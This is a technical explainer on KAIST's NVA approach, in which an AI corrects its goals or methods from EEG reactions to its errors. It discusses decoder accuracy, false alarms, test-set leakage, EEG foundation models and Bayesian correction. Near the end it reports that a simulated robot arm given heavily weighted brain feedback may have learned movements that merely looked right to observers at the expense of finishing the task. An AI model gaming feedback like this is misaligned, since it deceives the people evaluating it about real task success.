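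This is a serious problem for Holroyd and Coles's theory, but other evidence supports it. In *A neural reward prediction error revealed by a meta-analysis of ERPs using great grand averages*, Sambrook and Goslin (2015) measured and averaged the waveforms printed in earlier papers. During the FRN, the voltage depended on both the size and the likelihood of the reward, as a signed RPE should. They also found effects of unsigned surprise across much of the waveform. It seems that the EEG contains both kinds of information and that the difficulty is separating them.

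Hoy, Steiner and Knight (2021) tried to do this in *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing in human EEG*. Participants judged a time interval and received feedback. The task varied whether outcomes were good or bad, how large they were and how likely they were. The researchers used regression on individual trials to estimate how much each feature contributed to the EEG at different times, places and frequencies.

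At first they found what looked like an early signed reward prediction error (RPE), followed by a response to the size of the RPE regardless of its sign, and then a late frontal positivity that reflected the outcome's probability. But when they analysed wins and losses separately, they found that the signed response came from two unsigned ones. Losses produced a negativity in the theta range over the front of the head, while wins produced a positivity further back in the slower delta range, below about four cycles a second. Both responses grew with the size of the RPE.

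A little algebra explains how the two can look like one signed response. Suppose the voltage is −*k*|RPE| after a loss and +*k*|RPE| after a win, where *k* is a constant. Losses have negative RPEs and wins have positive ones, so in both cases

voltage = *k* × RPE

If *k* is 2 µV, an RPE of −0.5 produces −1 µV and one of +0.5 produces +1 µV. All the trials fall on one straight line, although two different processes produced them.

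This is less of a problem for NVA than it may seem, because the brain still responded differently to wins and losses, and a classifier could infer the sign from which response appears. It would need to use the frequency and location of the activity, since a single voltage at a single electrode would mix the two responses. The late response to probability might also help identify method errors. The frontal theta response to losses is a greater concern. Theta also follows surprises that involve no loss, so the classifier might misclassify a strange but harmless route as a bad outcome.

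Fouragnan, Queirazza and colleagues (2017) studied where the brain processes prediction errors in *Spatiotemporal neural characterization of prediction error valence and surprise during reward learning in humans*. They recorded EEG and fMRI simultaneously while people tried to find the most rewarding option as the odds periodically changed. From the EEG, they estimated how strongly each trial's response reflected whether the outcome was better or worse than expected (its valence), and how strongly it reflected the size of the surprise. They then looked for brain areas where the fMRI signal varied with these estimates.

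The two signals overlapped in time but came from mostly different brain areas. Valence correlated with activity in the brain's reward network, and surprise mainly with activity in areas that control attention. In a smaller network, the two effects added together. The researchers obtained both estimates from scalp recordings, which is encouraging for NVA. But because the signals overlap, NVA can't separate them by timing. It has to use the distribution of voltage over the head, which EEG measures only roughly.

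The categories in this debate also differ from NVA's. Fouragnan and colleagues defined surprise as the size of the RPE, which, unlike an SPE, depends on what is at stake. If the drink were worth 10 to the person instead of 1, losing it would produce an RPE of −8 instead of −0.8, while the SPE would remain 0.8. An experiment can therefore separate valence from surprise well without showing that a wrong goal differs from a wrong method.

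### What an experiment has to rule out

The EEG could differ between NVA's conditions for reasons other than the person's judgement of the AI, such as how rare each error is. If the robot pursues the wrong goal on 10% of trials and uses an odd method on 30%, goal errors should produce a larger P300 simply because they are rarer. Making the two errors equally common and equally unexpected would address this. Including a rare event that doesn't matter, such as the robot changing colour, would also help show the effect of rarity by itself.

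In *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures*, Pezzetta, Nicolardi and colleagues (2018) showed 25 young adults a virtual arm, as if it were their own, reaching for a glass, and made it miss more often than it succeeded. The misses still produced the typical error responses. This is good evidence that watching an action fail has an effect beyond surprise at a rare event. But all the failures were misses, so the experiment does not separate a wrong goal from an unusual method.

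Visual differences can mislead a classifier as well. A robot that heads for the wrong object looks different on the screen from one that takes a longer route to the right object, and the visual system responds to that difference within about 100 milliseconds. Experimenters can avoid this by keeping the picture the same and changing what the participant asked for or expects. For example, a robot's move towards a blue square is correct if the participant asked for blue and a goal error if the participant asked for red. For method errors, the robot can mostly take the left path in the first half of the experiment and the right path in the second, so that a right turn is surprising only in the first half.

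Eye movements may be the hardest problem, because people tend to follow a moving robot with their eyes. The front of the eye is positively charged relative to the back, so turning the eyes changes the voltage at nearby electrodes, often by far more than a brain response does. If goal errors draw the gaze towards the wrong object and method errors draw it along an unfamiliar path, a classifier could separate the two errors using eye movements instead of brain responses.

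Researchers can ask participants to keep their eyes on one point, record eye movements with extra electrodes or a camera, and remove the effect of those movements from the EEG. They can also train a classifier on the eye recordings alone. If this classifier separates goal errors from method errors about as well as the EEG classifier does, the experiment offers little evidence of two distinct brain responses, and a camera would be much more convenient than an electrode cap.

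## Classifying a single brain reaction

NVA has to classify each brain reaction on its own, because an AI that waited to average 100 reactions would have repeated its mistake 100 times. This is called single-trial decoding, and it is much harder than finding a pattern in an average.

In the earlier example, the reaction to a mistake was 5 µV high and the noise in one epoch had a standard deviation of 20 µV. Suppose a decoder measures the voltage once, at one electrode, and reports an error whenever the reading exceeds 2.5 µV, halfway between no reaction and a full one. If the noise follows a bell curve and errors are as common as correct moves, the decoder is right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

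A decoder can do better by combining many measurements of the same reaction. With *n* equally informative measurements and independent noise, its accuracy would be

Φ(0.125 × √*n*)

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Reaching 80% would take about 45 measurements. In practice it takes many more, because neighbouring electrodes and successive moments share much of their noise.

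### From voltages to probabilities

The first step is to filter the recording, keeping only the frequencies likely to contain the reaction. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, which also uses an observer's reactions to a robot, keeps 1 to 20 cycles a second (Hz). This range includes theta waves but excludes the hum of mains electricity at 50 or 60 Hz and much of the muscle activity. *NeuroLM* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps a wider range of 0.1 to 75 Hz and removes the mains hum with a separate filter.

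A filter for stored recordings can use the voltages before and after each moment, but a live system doesn't have the later voltages yet. Its filter therefore delays the waves slightly and can change their shape, so a decoder trained on recordings that were filtered using later voltages may lose accuracy in live use.

The next step removes artefacts, which are voltages that don't come from the brain. One method uses extra electrodes beside the eyes:

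cleaned voltage = measured voltage − *b* × eye voltage

Here *b* is the fraction of the eye signal that reaches the scalp electrode. If *b* is 0.1, a 200 µV blink adds 20 µV to the recording, four times the size of the brain reaction. Another method, independent component analysis, splits the recording into statistically independent sources, and researchers discard those that look like eye or muscle activity. A live system that discards a spoiled epoch gets no feedback on that action.

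The system then takes the EEG signal from a window after the AI's action. With 32 electrodes, 200 measurements a second and a window of 0.8 seconds, each reaction becomes a grid of 32 × 160 = 5,120 voltages. The AI can't learn what the person thought of a move until the window ends. If the robot moves every half second, it will have made its next move by then, and the two reactions will overlap.

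A neural network turns the grid into a score for each class. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* uses EEGNet, a small network designed for brain recordings. Some of its filters slide along the time axis and respond to particular rhythms or wave shapes. Others combine the electrodes into a weighted sum:

*y*(*t*) = *w*₁*V*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*V*₂(*t*) + … + *w*₃₂*V*₃₂(*t*)

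*V*₁(*t*) is the voltage at the first electrode at time *t*, and *w*₁ is its weight. Suitable weights strengthen activity with the right distribution over the head and partly cancel noise that the electrodes share. Training uses labelled examples to adjust the weights so that the network assigns a higher probability to the correct class.

The last step converts the scores into probabilities. For NVA's purpose there are four possible answers: no error, a goal error, a method error, or both. If class *k* has the score *z*ₖ, the usual formula is

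*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all four classes. Suppose the scores are 2 for no error, 1 for a method error, and 0 for each of the other two. The probabilities are then about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The AI can act on the likeliest answer, or ignore the reaction unless one kind of error passes a threshold.

KAIST's public account omits NVA's accuracy, the accuracy expected by chance, which network the researchers used, how they divided their recordings into training and test data, and whether "no error" is one of the classes. Readers therefore cannot work out from it how often the AI would receive the wrong correction.

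### Why accuracy can mislead

Suppose an AI makes a mistake on 10% of its steps, and a decoder classifies 80% of mistakes and 80% of correct steps correctly. In 1,000 steps there are 100 mistakes, and the decoder detects 80 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 180 of the 900 correct steps. So only 80 of its 260 alarms, or 31%, are real. If the AI changed course at every alarm, it would usually abandon a step the person was happy with.

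A useless decoder that never raised an alarm would be right on 90% of these steps, so it would look more accurate. Researchers often avoid this problem by reporting balanced accuracy, which Jiang and colleagues define as the share of each class that the decoder identifies correctly, averaged over all classes. The useless decoder identifies all of the correct steps and none of the mistakes, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The other decoder's is 80%. But balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how rare mistakes are, so it can't show how many alarms are false.

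Experimenters usually want many errors to study, which makes false alarms seem less of a problem than they would be at home. *Deep Transfer Learning for Error Decoding from Non-Invasive EEG* (2017) used recordings from four people who steered a mobile robot through a brain–computer interface, with errors on about 25% of trials. At that rate, 57% of the hypothetical decoder's alarms would be real. If the AI erred on only 2% of steps, about 8% would be real, so the same decoder's alarms become less reliable as the AI improves.

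One remedy is to wait for a second alarm. Suppose the robot repeats each of the 260 actions that caused an alarm, and the decoder's errors are independent each time. The decoder would raise a second alarm for 64 of the 80 real mistakes and 36 of the 180 correct actions, so 64% of the second alarms would be real. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a mistake by 0.8/0.2 = 4, from 1:9 to 4:9 and then to 16:9. But the robot has to make the mistake twice, and 36 of the original 100 mistakes would not produce two alarms.

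The errors may well not be independent. If the robot's turn draws the person's eyes the same way each time, the voltage from that eye movement may trigger a false alarm each time. A loose electrode can spoil several recordings in a row, and overlapping windows contain some of the same noise. Suppose that after one false alarm, the chance of another on the same behaviour is 60% instead of 20%. The second round would then produce 108 false alarms and 64 real ones, so only 37% would be real and the second alarm would have added very little.

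NVA also has to identify the kind of error, and overall accuracy can be above chance even when a decoder fails at this. A decoder might recognise 80% of errors and 80% of correct steps, but choose at random among goal error, method error and both. It would then label only about 27% of each kind of error correctly. Its balanced accuracy would be 40%, compared with 25% from guessing among the four classes, although it couldn't tell a wrong goal from a wrong method. To show that NVA can distinguish them, the researchers would need to report how often the decoder confuses each class with each of the others.

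The network's probabilities can also be misleading. Researchers often train with equal numbers of each class so that the network doesn't simply learn to answer "no error". Its probabilities are then based on all four classes being equally common. For example, the network might give 70% to a goal error, 20% to no error and 5% to each of the others, when in use 90% of steps are correct, 4% are goal errors, 4% are method errors and 2% are both. Multiplying each probability by the true frequency of its class and rescaling the results to add up to 100% lowers the probability of a goal error to 13% and raises that of no error to 85%, so the AI should carry on.

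### New people, days and headsets

A decoder can work well for one person and badly for another. Brains fold differently, so the same activity can produce its highest voltage at different electrodes. Timing also varies between people, and a delay of 100 milliseconds in a 5 Hz theta wave puts a trough where a network was trained to detect a peak.

Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), tested 12 models on 13 EEG datasets, including tests on people whose data the models had not trained on. In one set of results, a single network's balanced accuracy ranged from 68% to 91% across ten people, so a new user could not know from the average what accuracy to expect. This difference would matter a lot for NVA. If the AI errs on 10% of steps and the decoder recognises errors and correct steps equally well, about 19% of alarms would be real at 68% accuracy and 53% at 91%.

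The same person's recordings also change from day to day. The cap may sit a centimetre further back, the gel under an electrode may dry out, and the person may be tired or have grown used to the robot. A decoder fitted to a particular person can still work well in later sessions, but someone using NVA at home would need a way to notice when it had stopped working.

Changing the headset can cause more trouble. EEG measures the voltage between each electrode and a reference, so moving the reference from an earlobe to the top of the head changes every number in the recording. Cheaper headsets also have fewer electrodes. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) tests models with sets of 3 to 64 electrodes. For one task based on event-related potentials, the smallest set has three electrodes on the midline towards the back of the head, a good place to find the P300. Only sets of 19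 or more include the electrodes on the midline at the front, where frontal theta is strong. A headset with few electrodes could therefore detect surprise well but disappointment poorly.

Microsoft's Yansen Wang expects earbud-like devices could eventually measure brain signals for everyday services, as Kim Mi-jeong reported from the Seoul research day. Earbuds would be much more convenient than a cap, but they sit far from the front and centre of the head, where many of the known error responses are strongest. A decoder made for a cap would therefore not transfer to them directly.

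The usual solution is calibration, in which each new user provides some labelled examples before using the system. This can take a long time when mistakes are rare. If NVA needed 100 examples of each kind of error and the AI erred on 10% of its steps, the user would have to watch 3,000 steps, which would take 100 minutes at two seconds each. The four people who steered the robot in *Deep Transfer Learning for Error Decoding from Non-Invasive EEG* averaged about 3,000 trials each. Making the AI err more often could shorten calibration, but frequent errors are less surprising and may produce different reactions.

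Another solution is to train on many people first and then adjust the network with a few examples from the new user. This reduces the work, but training still requires correct labels. Researchers normally label a reaction according to what the AI did. If a participant didn't notice or care about a wrong turn, the recording is labeled "error" even though it contains no reaction to an error.

### Keeping test data separate

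Researchers measure a decoder's accuracy on recordings that it was not trained on, and the result can depend heavily on how they choose those recordings. If they cut a long recording into overlapping windows, shuffle them and test on a random fifth, many test windows will share data with a training window. The network can then score well by recognising data from its training set, an advantage it will lose on recordings from a new session.

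Splitting whole trials at random avoids the overlap but leaves the same people in both the training and test sets. This can inflate accuracy if the mix of error types differs between people. Suppose 70% of the errors that half the participants saw were goal errors and the rest were method errors, while the other half saw the reverse. A network could then classify 70% of errors correctly by recognising each person's brainwaves and guessing that person's more common error, without learning anything about how people react to either kind.

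The strictest common test leaves out one person at a time. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* trains its decoder on 11 of its 12 participants and tests it on the twelfth, repeating this until each participant has been left out once. This estimates how well the decoder would work for someone new. Testing on later trials from the same people instead estimates how well it would work after calibration.

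The same paper can use both kinds of split. For emotion recognition, Jiang and colleagues trained on the first nine trials of each session and tested on the last three, so the same 15 people appeared in both sets. For mental workload, they trained on 26 people and tested on five others. The emotion results are therefore little evidence of how well the model would work on new people. The workload results do test this, but they depend heavily on which five people were in the test set.

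Information about the test data can also get into training in less obvious ways. Researchers might choose the electrodes that separate the classes best in the whole dataset, or try 20 versions of a network and publish the one with the best test score. They can avoid this by making such choices on a third set, called the validation set, and keeping the test set until the end.

A decoder can also score above chance by luck when the test set is small. With 80 test reactions and four equally common classes, a decoder that guesses gets 20 right on average, but about one time in 20 it gets 27 or more. That is an accuracy of about 34%, so a reported score at that level could come from guessing. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the labels many times, retraining the decoder each time, and counting how often it does as well as it did with the real labels.

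A new decoder can also look good because the model it was compared with was poorly tuned. *EEG-FM-Audit* criticises studies of large EEG models for not making clear how they tuned the conventional networks used for comparison. If a team spends months tuning its own model but runs the older one with default settings, any difference in performance may mostly be due to the extra tuning.

Even a fair average can hide harm in individual cases. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) considers systems that already make predictions from other information and then add EEG. For each decision, it calculates

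gain = loss without EEG − loss with EEG

where the loss measures how bad the prediction was. A positive gain means that EEG helped, and a negative one means that it made the prediction worse. The method also compares the result with predictions made from randomly mismatched EEG. If a brain recording from another moment improves the prediction just as much, the improvement did not come from the person's reaction to that event. The same check would suit NVA, because a robot can often guess from its own task that it has gone wrong.

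### Microsoft Research Asia's foundation models

Microsoft Research Asia deals with differences from person to person and from device to device mainly through foundation models, which are large networks trained on many recordings before being adapted to a particular task. Dongsheng Li described one to Kim Mi-jeong that accepts a recording and a question in ordinary language, such as whether a seizure occurred in a certain stretch. Until now, researchers have usually built a separate model for each task, such as detecting seizures or classifying sleep.

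NeuroLM, which Li and Wang helped to develop, divides each electrode's signal into one-second pieces and replaces each piece with the closest of 8,192 learned codes, much as a language model divides text into words and parts of words. A version of the language model GPT-2 then learns to predict the next code at every electrode. Finally, the researchers train this model on questions and answers about six datasets. In all, NeuroLM learned from about 25,000 hours of EEG.

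The table compares the balanced accuracy of the largest version of NeuroLM with that of LaBraM, an earlier foundation model that researchers have to adapt separately to each task.

| Task | Classes | Chance | NeuroLM | LaBraM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal recording | 2 | 50% | 79.7% | 81.4% |
| Type of event in a clinical recording | 6 | 17% | 46.8% | 64.1% |
| Emotion while watching videos | 3 | 33% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
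| Stage of sleep | 5 | 20% | 57.6% | 72.9% |
| High or low mental workload | 2 | 50% | 63.5% | 66.1% |
| Seizure, slowing or background | 3 | 33% | 68.5% | 76.3% |

LaBraM did better than NeuroLM on every task, although it was trained on only 2,500 hours of recordings. This is partly because NeuroLM uses one model for all the tasks. The smallest version of NeuroLM scored 67.4% on sleep, almost ten points more than the largest. Jiang and colleagues found that larger versions were more prone to overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training data that do not carry over to new recordings.

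Other comparisons also show modest gains. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models on ten tasks, using data from people who were not in the training set. The best model averaged 70.7% after the researchers retrained the whole network for each task, compared with 64.7% for the much smaller EEGNet. When they retrained only the final layer, every foundation model did worse than EEGNet. A foundation model might therefore improve NVA's decoder, but it would probably still need a lot of training on reactions to goal and method errors.

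At the Seoul research day, Wang said that a foundation model trained on EEG had raised average performance by 5.4 percentage points. This is not a measure of NVA's accuracy, and KAIST does not say whether NVA uses a foundation model.

Li judges that seizure and sleep decoding work fairly well, while decoding imagined letters remains only a little above chance. NVA's task falls somewhere in between. Seizures and sleep produce strong patterns that last for many seconds or minutes, and the sleep test in the table used 30 seconds of EEG for each answer. A reaction to a robot's mistake lasts only about one second. But NVA has only a few classes to distinguish, and the exact time of the robot's action is known.

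Li told Kim Mi-jeong that the largest public EEG dataset holds only about 10,000 hours, and that a hundred times as much data would make more tasks solvable. Jiang and colleagues give a higher figure of about 24,000 hours for the collection from Temple University Hospital in the United States, which provided nearly all of NeuroLM's training data. But these are clinical recordings of patients, and few are likely to show anyone reacting to a machine's mistake. Two datasets from P300 interfaces contributed only 46 hours to NeuroLM's training, about 0.2% of the total. For NVA, a few hundred hours of recordings of people watching AIs make different kinds of mistakes might be more useful than another 10,000 hours from hospitals.

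## How the AI corrects itself, and what the simulations showed

Once the decoder has classified a reaction, the part of NVA that KAIST calls a "human–AI synergy algorithm" decides what the AI should change. After an SPE, the AI keeps its goal and changes how it acts. After an RPE, it searches again for what the person wants.

KAIST gives no separate rule for a reaction that signals both errors, but a caption in its release describes the AI as correcting the goal and the action together. It would make sense to settle the goal first, because a smoother route doesn't help if the robot is taking a cup to the wrong person.

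This rule doesn't specify, for example, how strong a signal has to be before the AI acts on it or which goal the AI should try next. KAIST's release contains no equations, so the calculations below are an illustration with invented numbers, not KAIST's own method.

### A worked example with the cup

A person at a table reaches for a cup that is too far away, while a guest sits opposite. A robot gives a probability of 0.6 to the goal "drink" and 0.4 to "hand over". Researchers call these probabilities the robot's beliefs. After each observation *o*, Bayes' rule updates the belief *b*(*g*) in each goal *g*:

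new *b*(*g*) = *P*(*o*|*g*) × *b*(*g*) / Σₕ *P*(*o*|*h*) × *b*(*h*)

Here *P*(*o*|*g*) is the probability of the observation if *g* is the person's goal. The sum runs over every possible goal *h*, so that the new beliefs add up to 1.

The robot first observes the reach. If people would reach for the cup 90% of the time under either goal, the robot's belief in "drink" stays at 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6.

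The robot then acts on the likelier goal and slides the cup to the person, and the decoder reports an RPE. Suppose it does this in 80% of goal errors and 20% of other cases. If the person wanted to drink, the report is a false alarm, which had a probability of 0.2. If they wanted to hand the cup over, the report is correct and had a probability of 0.8. So

new *b*(drink) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12/0.44 ≈ 0.27

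The belief in "hand over" rises to 0.73, and the robot takes the cup to the guest. A single noisy reading was enough because the robot was not very sure to begin with. If its belief in "drink" had been 0.9, the same reading would have lowered it only to 0.69, and the robot would have carried on.

The absence of a report is also evidence. The decoder reports nothing 80% of the time when the goal is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, so getting no report would have raised the belief in "drink" from 0.6 to 0.86.

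An SPE report changes the robot's choice of method instead. Suppose the robot can either slide the cup or lift it, and weights each method by its estimate of how likely the person is to expect it, giving 0.7 to sliding and 0.3 to lifting. It slides the cup, and the decoder reports an SPE with the same reliability as before. The weight of sliding falls to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37, and that of lifting rises to about 0.63. The belief in "drink" stays at 0.6, so the robot would still bring the person the cup but would now lift it.

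Finding the right goal is harder when there are more than two candidates. Suppose the person might also want the cup in the dishwasher, and the robot's beliefs are 0.5 for "drink", 0.3 for "hand over" and 0.2 for "dishwasher". After an RPE report they become 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32. The report makes "drink" less likely but leaves the odds between the other two goals at 3 to 2. With ten equally likely goals and a perfect decoder, a robot that tried one goal at a time would need 5.5 attempts on average. It would never find the person's goal if that goal was not on its list.

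### When the decoder reports both errors

Because a wrong goal usually causes both errors, a robot that updates its goal and its method separately could give up a good method.

The AI can avoid this by considering every combination of goal and expected method. For the table below, suppose the robot has just slid the cup to the person. The decoder reports an SPE 80% of the time if either the goal or the method was wrong, and 20% if both were right. RPE reports are as reliable as before, and the decoder's mistakes about SPEs and RPEs are independent.

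| Decoder's report | Belief in "drink" | Weight of sliding |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| No error | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| SPE only | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| RPE only | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.65 |

A report of both errors now counts almost entirely against the goal. The weight of sliding falls only to 0.65, compared with 0.37 when the robot treated the SPE separately. An RPE alone hardly lowers the belief in "drink", because a wrong goal would normally have caused an SPE too. This robot would carry on after an RPE alone, while KAIST's rule would make it search for a new goal. The better response depends on how often the two errors occur together in the task.

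### Inferring goals from behaviour

NVA's main competitor is a robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning to work out the goal from what the person does. The robot looks for the reward that would explain the person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it.

People don't always choose the best action for their goal, so the robot needs a model of how consistent they are. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, use a common one:

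*P*(*a*|*θ*) ∝ exp(β × *Q*(*a*, *θ*))

Here *θ* is the person's goal, and *Q*(*a*, *θ*) measures how well things should turn out if the person takes action *a*. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If two actions have values of 1 and 0, the person chooses the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and 99% of the time when β = 5. The robot puts these probabilities into Bayes' rule, as it did with the reach.

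Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the goal. In the cooperative version, the person knows the robot is still learning the goal and so has a reason to make it obvious, perhaps by pointing at the guest before reaching for the cup.

Fisac and colleagues tested the difference in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen where a person and a robot cook together. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped spinach. Only the robot can purée or toast. In one example, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. The person waits instead of adding spinach. A robot using the standard method fails to work out the recipe. A robot that expects the person to be informative infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps make soup.

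With four recipes and β = 5, the cooperative method produced the right meal 97% of the time and the standard method 46%. With β = 1, the figures were 29% and 24%, because the simulated person acted too erratically for either method to learn much.

These simulated people also knew what the robot currently believed. Li and colleagues removed that assumption. In their method, the simulated person has to estimate the robot's beliefs from its actions, using a particle filter, which keeps many guesses at once and favours those that best fit what the robot does. Li and colleagues also give a condition for the robot to identify the goal reliably. For every wrong goal *θ*, the sum

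Σₜ log [*P*(*a*ₜ|true goal) / *P*(*a*ₜ|*θ*)]

has to keep growing without limit, where *a*ₜ is the person's action at step *t*. In other words, the person must keep doing things that fit the true goal better than the alternatives.

Reaching for the cup adds log(0.9/0.9) = 0 to this sum, however many times the person does it. With two goals and a decoder that is right 80% of the time, a decoded reaction adds log 4, or about 1.39, when the decoder is right and subtracts the same amount when it is wrong, so each reaction adds about 0.83 on average. The best argument for NVA is that it provides evidence even when the person's behaviour doesn't distinguish between the goals.

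But that situation may not last long. If a robot brings someone a cup meant for their guest, the person will probably push it across the table, which reveals their goal without EEG. The brain signal helps most when the robot needs to know the goal sooner, or when the person has difficulty speaking or moving. KAIST lists rehabilitation robots for such patients among the possible uses.

The brain signal also avoids misunderstandings about conventions. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person presses a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. The obvious convention is that the blue button means the blue object, but the opposite works just as well if both partners expect it. If they expect different conventions, they misunderstand each other. People don't choose how their brains react to a mistake, so they don't have to agree with the robot on what the reaction means,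 but the decoder still has to learn this from labelled examples.

### What the simulations compared

KAIST's simulations compared a model that used both RPEs and SPEs with models that used only one of these brain signals or only the person's behaviour. When the person's goal suddenly changed, the model with both signals adapted faster and reduced mismatches more effectively than the others. KAIST also reports that its method adapted faster than existing approaches when some of the brain feedback was missing.

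The release gives no figures for these results. It also omits the task the simulated AI performed, the number of runs and the share of feedback that was missing. Xu's thesis used grid games, and according to KAIST, Xu supervised a student project in summer 2025 on human–AI collaboration in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Neither source connects these games with the 2026 simulations, though either kind of game would suit such a test.

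This result is expected from the correction rule. After a change of goal, a model with only SPEs keeps looking for better ways to pursue the old goal. A model with only RPEs can find the new goal but gets no brain feedback on its method. A model that relies on behaviour has to wait until the person does something that fits one goal better than the other.

The comparison was also fairly easy for the model with both signals, because it had more information than its competitors. It should have performed better as long as the simulated signals were better than chance and the algorithm used them sensibly. A harder test would include a model with a single, equally accurate "mistake" signal, to show whether separating the two errors helps. Letting the simulated person press a button instead would show whether reading the brain is worthwhile.

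The choice of behavioural model also matters. In ChefWorld, success doubled when the simulated person acted informatively and the robot expected this. KAIST does not say whether the partner in its behaviour-only model tried to be helpful. If not, NVA's advantage over a good behavioural model may be smaller than the simulations suggest.

### A sudden change of goal

Adapting to a new goal is difficult because repeated success strengthens the robot's belief in the old one. Suppose it has brought the person many drinks and its belief in "drink" has reached 0.99, but the person now wants the cup for the guest. Each RPE report multiplies the odds of "hand over" by 4, from 1:99 to 4:99, 16:99, 64:99 and 256:99, so it takes four reports for "hand over" to become more likely than "drink". The decoder also misses one goal error in five, and the robot counts each miss as evidence for "drink", so on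 average it would make nearly seven mistakes before switching.

The robot can adapt faster if it always allows for a change of goal. If *c* is the chance that the person switches between the two goals before the next action, the robot first adjusts its belief:

adjusted *b*(drink) = (1 − *c*) × *b*(drink) + *c* × *b*(hand over)

With *c* = 0.05, this lowers the belief from 0.99 to 0.94. One RPE report then reduces it to 0.80. After another adjustment, a second report reduces it to 0.45. The robot now switches after two reports in a row instead of four.

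But two false alarms in a row would also make the robot give up a correct goal. A simulation in which the goal changes often favours a robot that switches goals easily, while a simulation in which it rarely changes favours one that switches less readily. Fast adaptation is therefore not enough to judge the models by. We would also need to know how often each model abandoned a goal that was still right, which KAIST's release doesn't report.

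### Missing feedback

A missing signal is different from a brain signal that shows no error. If the robot detects that an electrode has come loose, it should leave its belief in "drink" at 0.6. If it mistakes the missing signal for a sign of no error, it will wrongly raise that belief to 0.86.

The robot can allow for lost reports even if it can't detect each one. Suppose it loses 30% of the decoder's reports at random and can't tell a lost report from one that was never sent. It would then receive an RPE report after 56% of goal errors and 14% of other actions. Silence should now raise the belief in "drink" only to 0.75. An RPE report that does arrive should change the belief as much as before, because it is still four times as likely after a goal error as after any other action.

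Gaps in real feedback aren't random. People move when something surprises them, and movement spoils EEG recordings. If a person leans forward to rescue a cup, the system may lose the reaction it most needs. Deleting feedback at random is the simplest way to simulate these gaps, but deleting more of it after mistakes than after correct actions would be more realistic.

### What a simulated brain signal assumes

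Researchers can simulate NVA's feedback in two main ways. They can generate the reports directly, for example by making 80% of them correct, or they can feed recorded EEG from real people into the decoder. Recorded EEG contains real noise, but the people were reacting to something other than the simulated AI. KAIST didn't specify in its release which method the team used.

The outcome of a simulation can depend on the decoder accuracy it assumes. In earlier work from the same laboratory, Kim's thesis reported 61.3% accuracy for SPEs and 58.4% for RPEs on an existing two-stage choice task, but 97.4% for RPEs in a new, more realistic task. If the decoder recognised goal errors and other cases equally well, an RPE report at 58.4% accuracy would lower the belief in "drink" from 0.6 to 0.52, and the robot would carry on. At 97.4%, the belief would fall to 0.04. A simulation based on the higher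 accuracy would therefore make the correction algorithm look far better, though neither accuracy figure is NVA's own.

A fixed accuracy also leaves out the differences between users and sessions. Chiang explains in *A Closed-loop Adaptive Brain-computer Interface Framework* that these differences usually require a long calibration before each use. A simulation can include them by giving each simulated user a different accuracy and changing it over time.

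People may also expect different things from the same robot. Kim Mi-jeong reported that Microsoft's Yansen Wang said at the Seoul research day that people can go through different mental processes while doing the same task. Someone who plans the robot's whole route may notice a detour at the first turn, while someone who cares only about the cup may never notice it. If every simulated person has the same expectations, the AI only has to learn one set of preferences.

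A simulation can easily leave out the delay between an action and the report on it. In a turn-based game, the robot can wait for each report before it moves again, but in a kitchen it may move before the report arrives. It could slide the cup to the wrong person and get the report while turning towards the sink. If it links each report to its latest action, it would learn that turning was the mistake.

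Reactions also fade as people get used to an error. Suppose the decoder's detection rate for goal errors falls from 80% to 40%, while its false alarm rate stays at 20%. When the decoder detects no error, the robot should then raise its belief in "drink" from 0.6 to 0.67. If it still assumes the 80% detection rate, it will raise that belief to 0.86.

### Learning from an unreliable decoder

Dongsheng Li's answer to decoding errors, in the interview with Kim Mi-jeong, was that the AI can still improve by working with the person.

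The AI could, for example, learn how far to trust the decoder. Suppose the robot assumed that RPE reports follow 80% of goal errors and 20% of other actions, but then finds that the true figures are 60% and 40%. A report should then lower its belief in "drink" only from 0.6 to 0.5. The two goals are now equally likely, so the robot could wait for the person's next movement or ask a question instead of switching goals at once.

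To learn this, the robot has to find out which reports were wrong. The robot can't reliably do this from the brain signal alone, so it needs other evidence, such as whether the person drinks from the cup or passes it on. Li's argument is convincing for tasks that regularly provide this evidence, but weaker when the person can't move or speak, because the robot would have few other ways to check its readings.

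*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* shows that imperfect brain feedback can help or hurt an AI's learning, depending on how much weight it gets. A simulated robot arm succeeded in 22% of attempts when it learned from the task reward alone. Adding the decoded brain feedback with a weight of 0.3 raised this to 37%, but a weight of 0.5 reduced it to 14%. The results varied widely, so the exact figures are uncertain. At the highest weight, the arm succeeded less often but moved more efficiently than it did without brain feedback. It may have learned to make movements that looked right to an observer at the expense of finishing the task.

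### Why a live test is different

In a closed loop, a live person's decoded signals change the AI's behaviour, and the person then reacts to the change. KAIST's release does not report a closed-loop test of NVA, although other groups have run them with simpler error signals.

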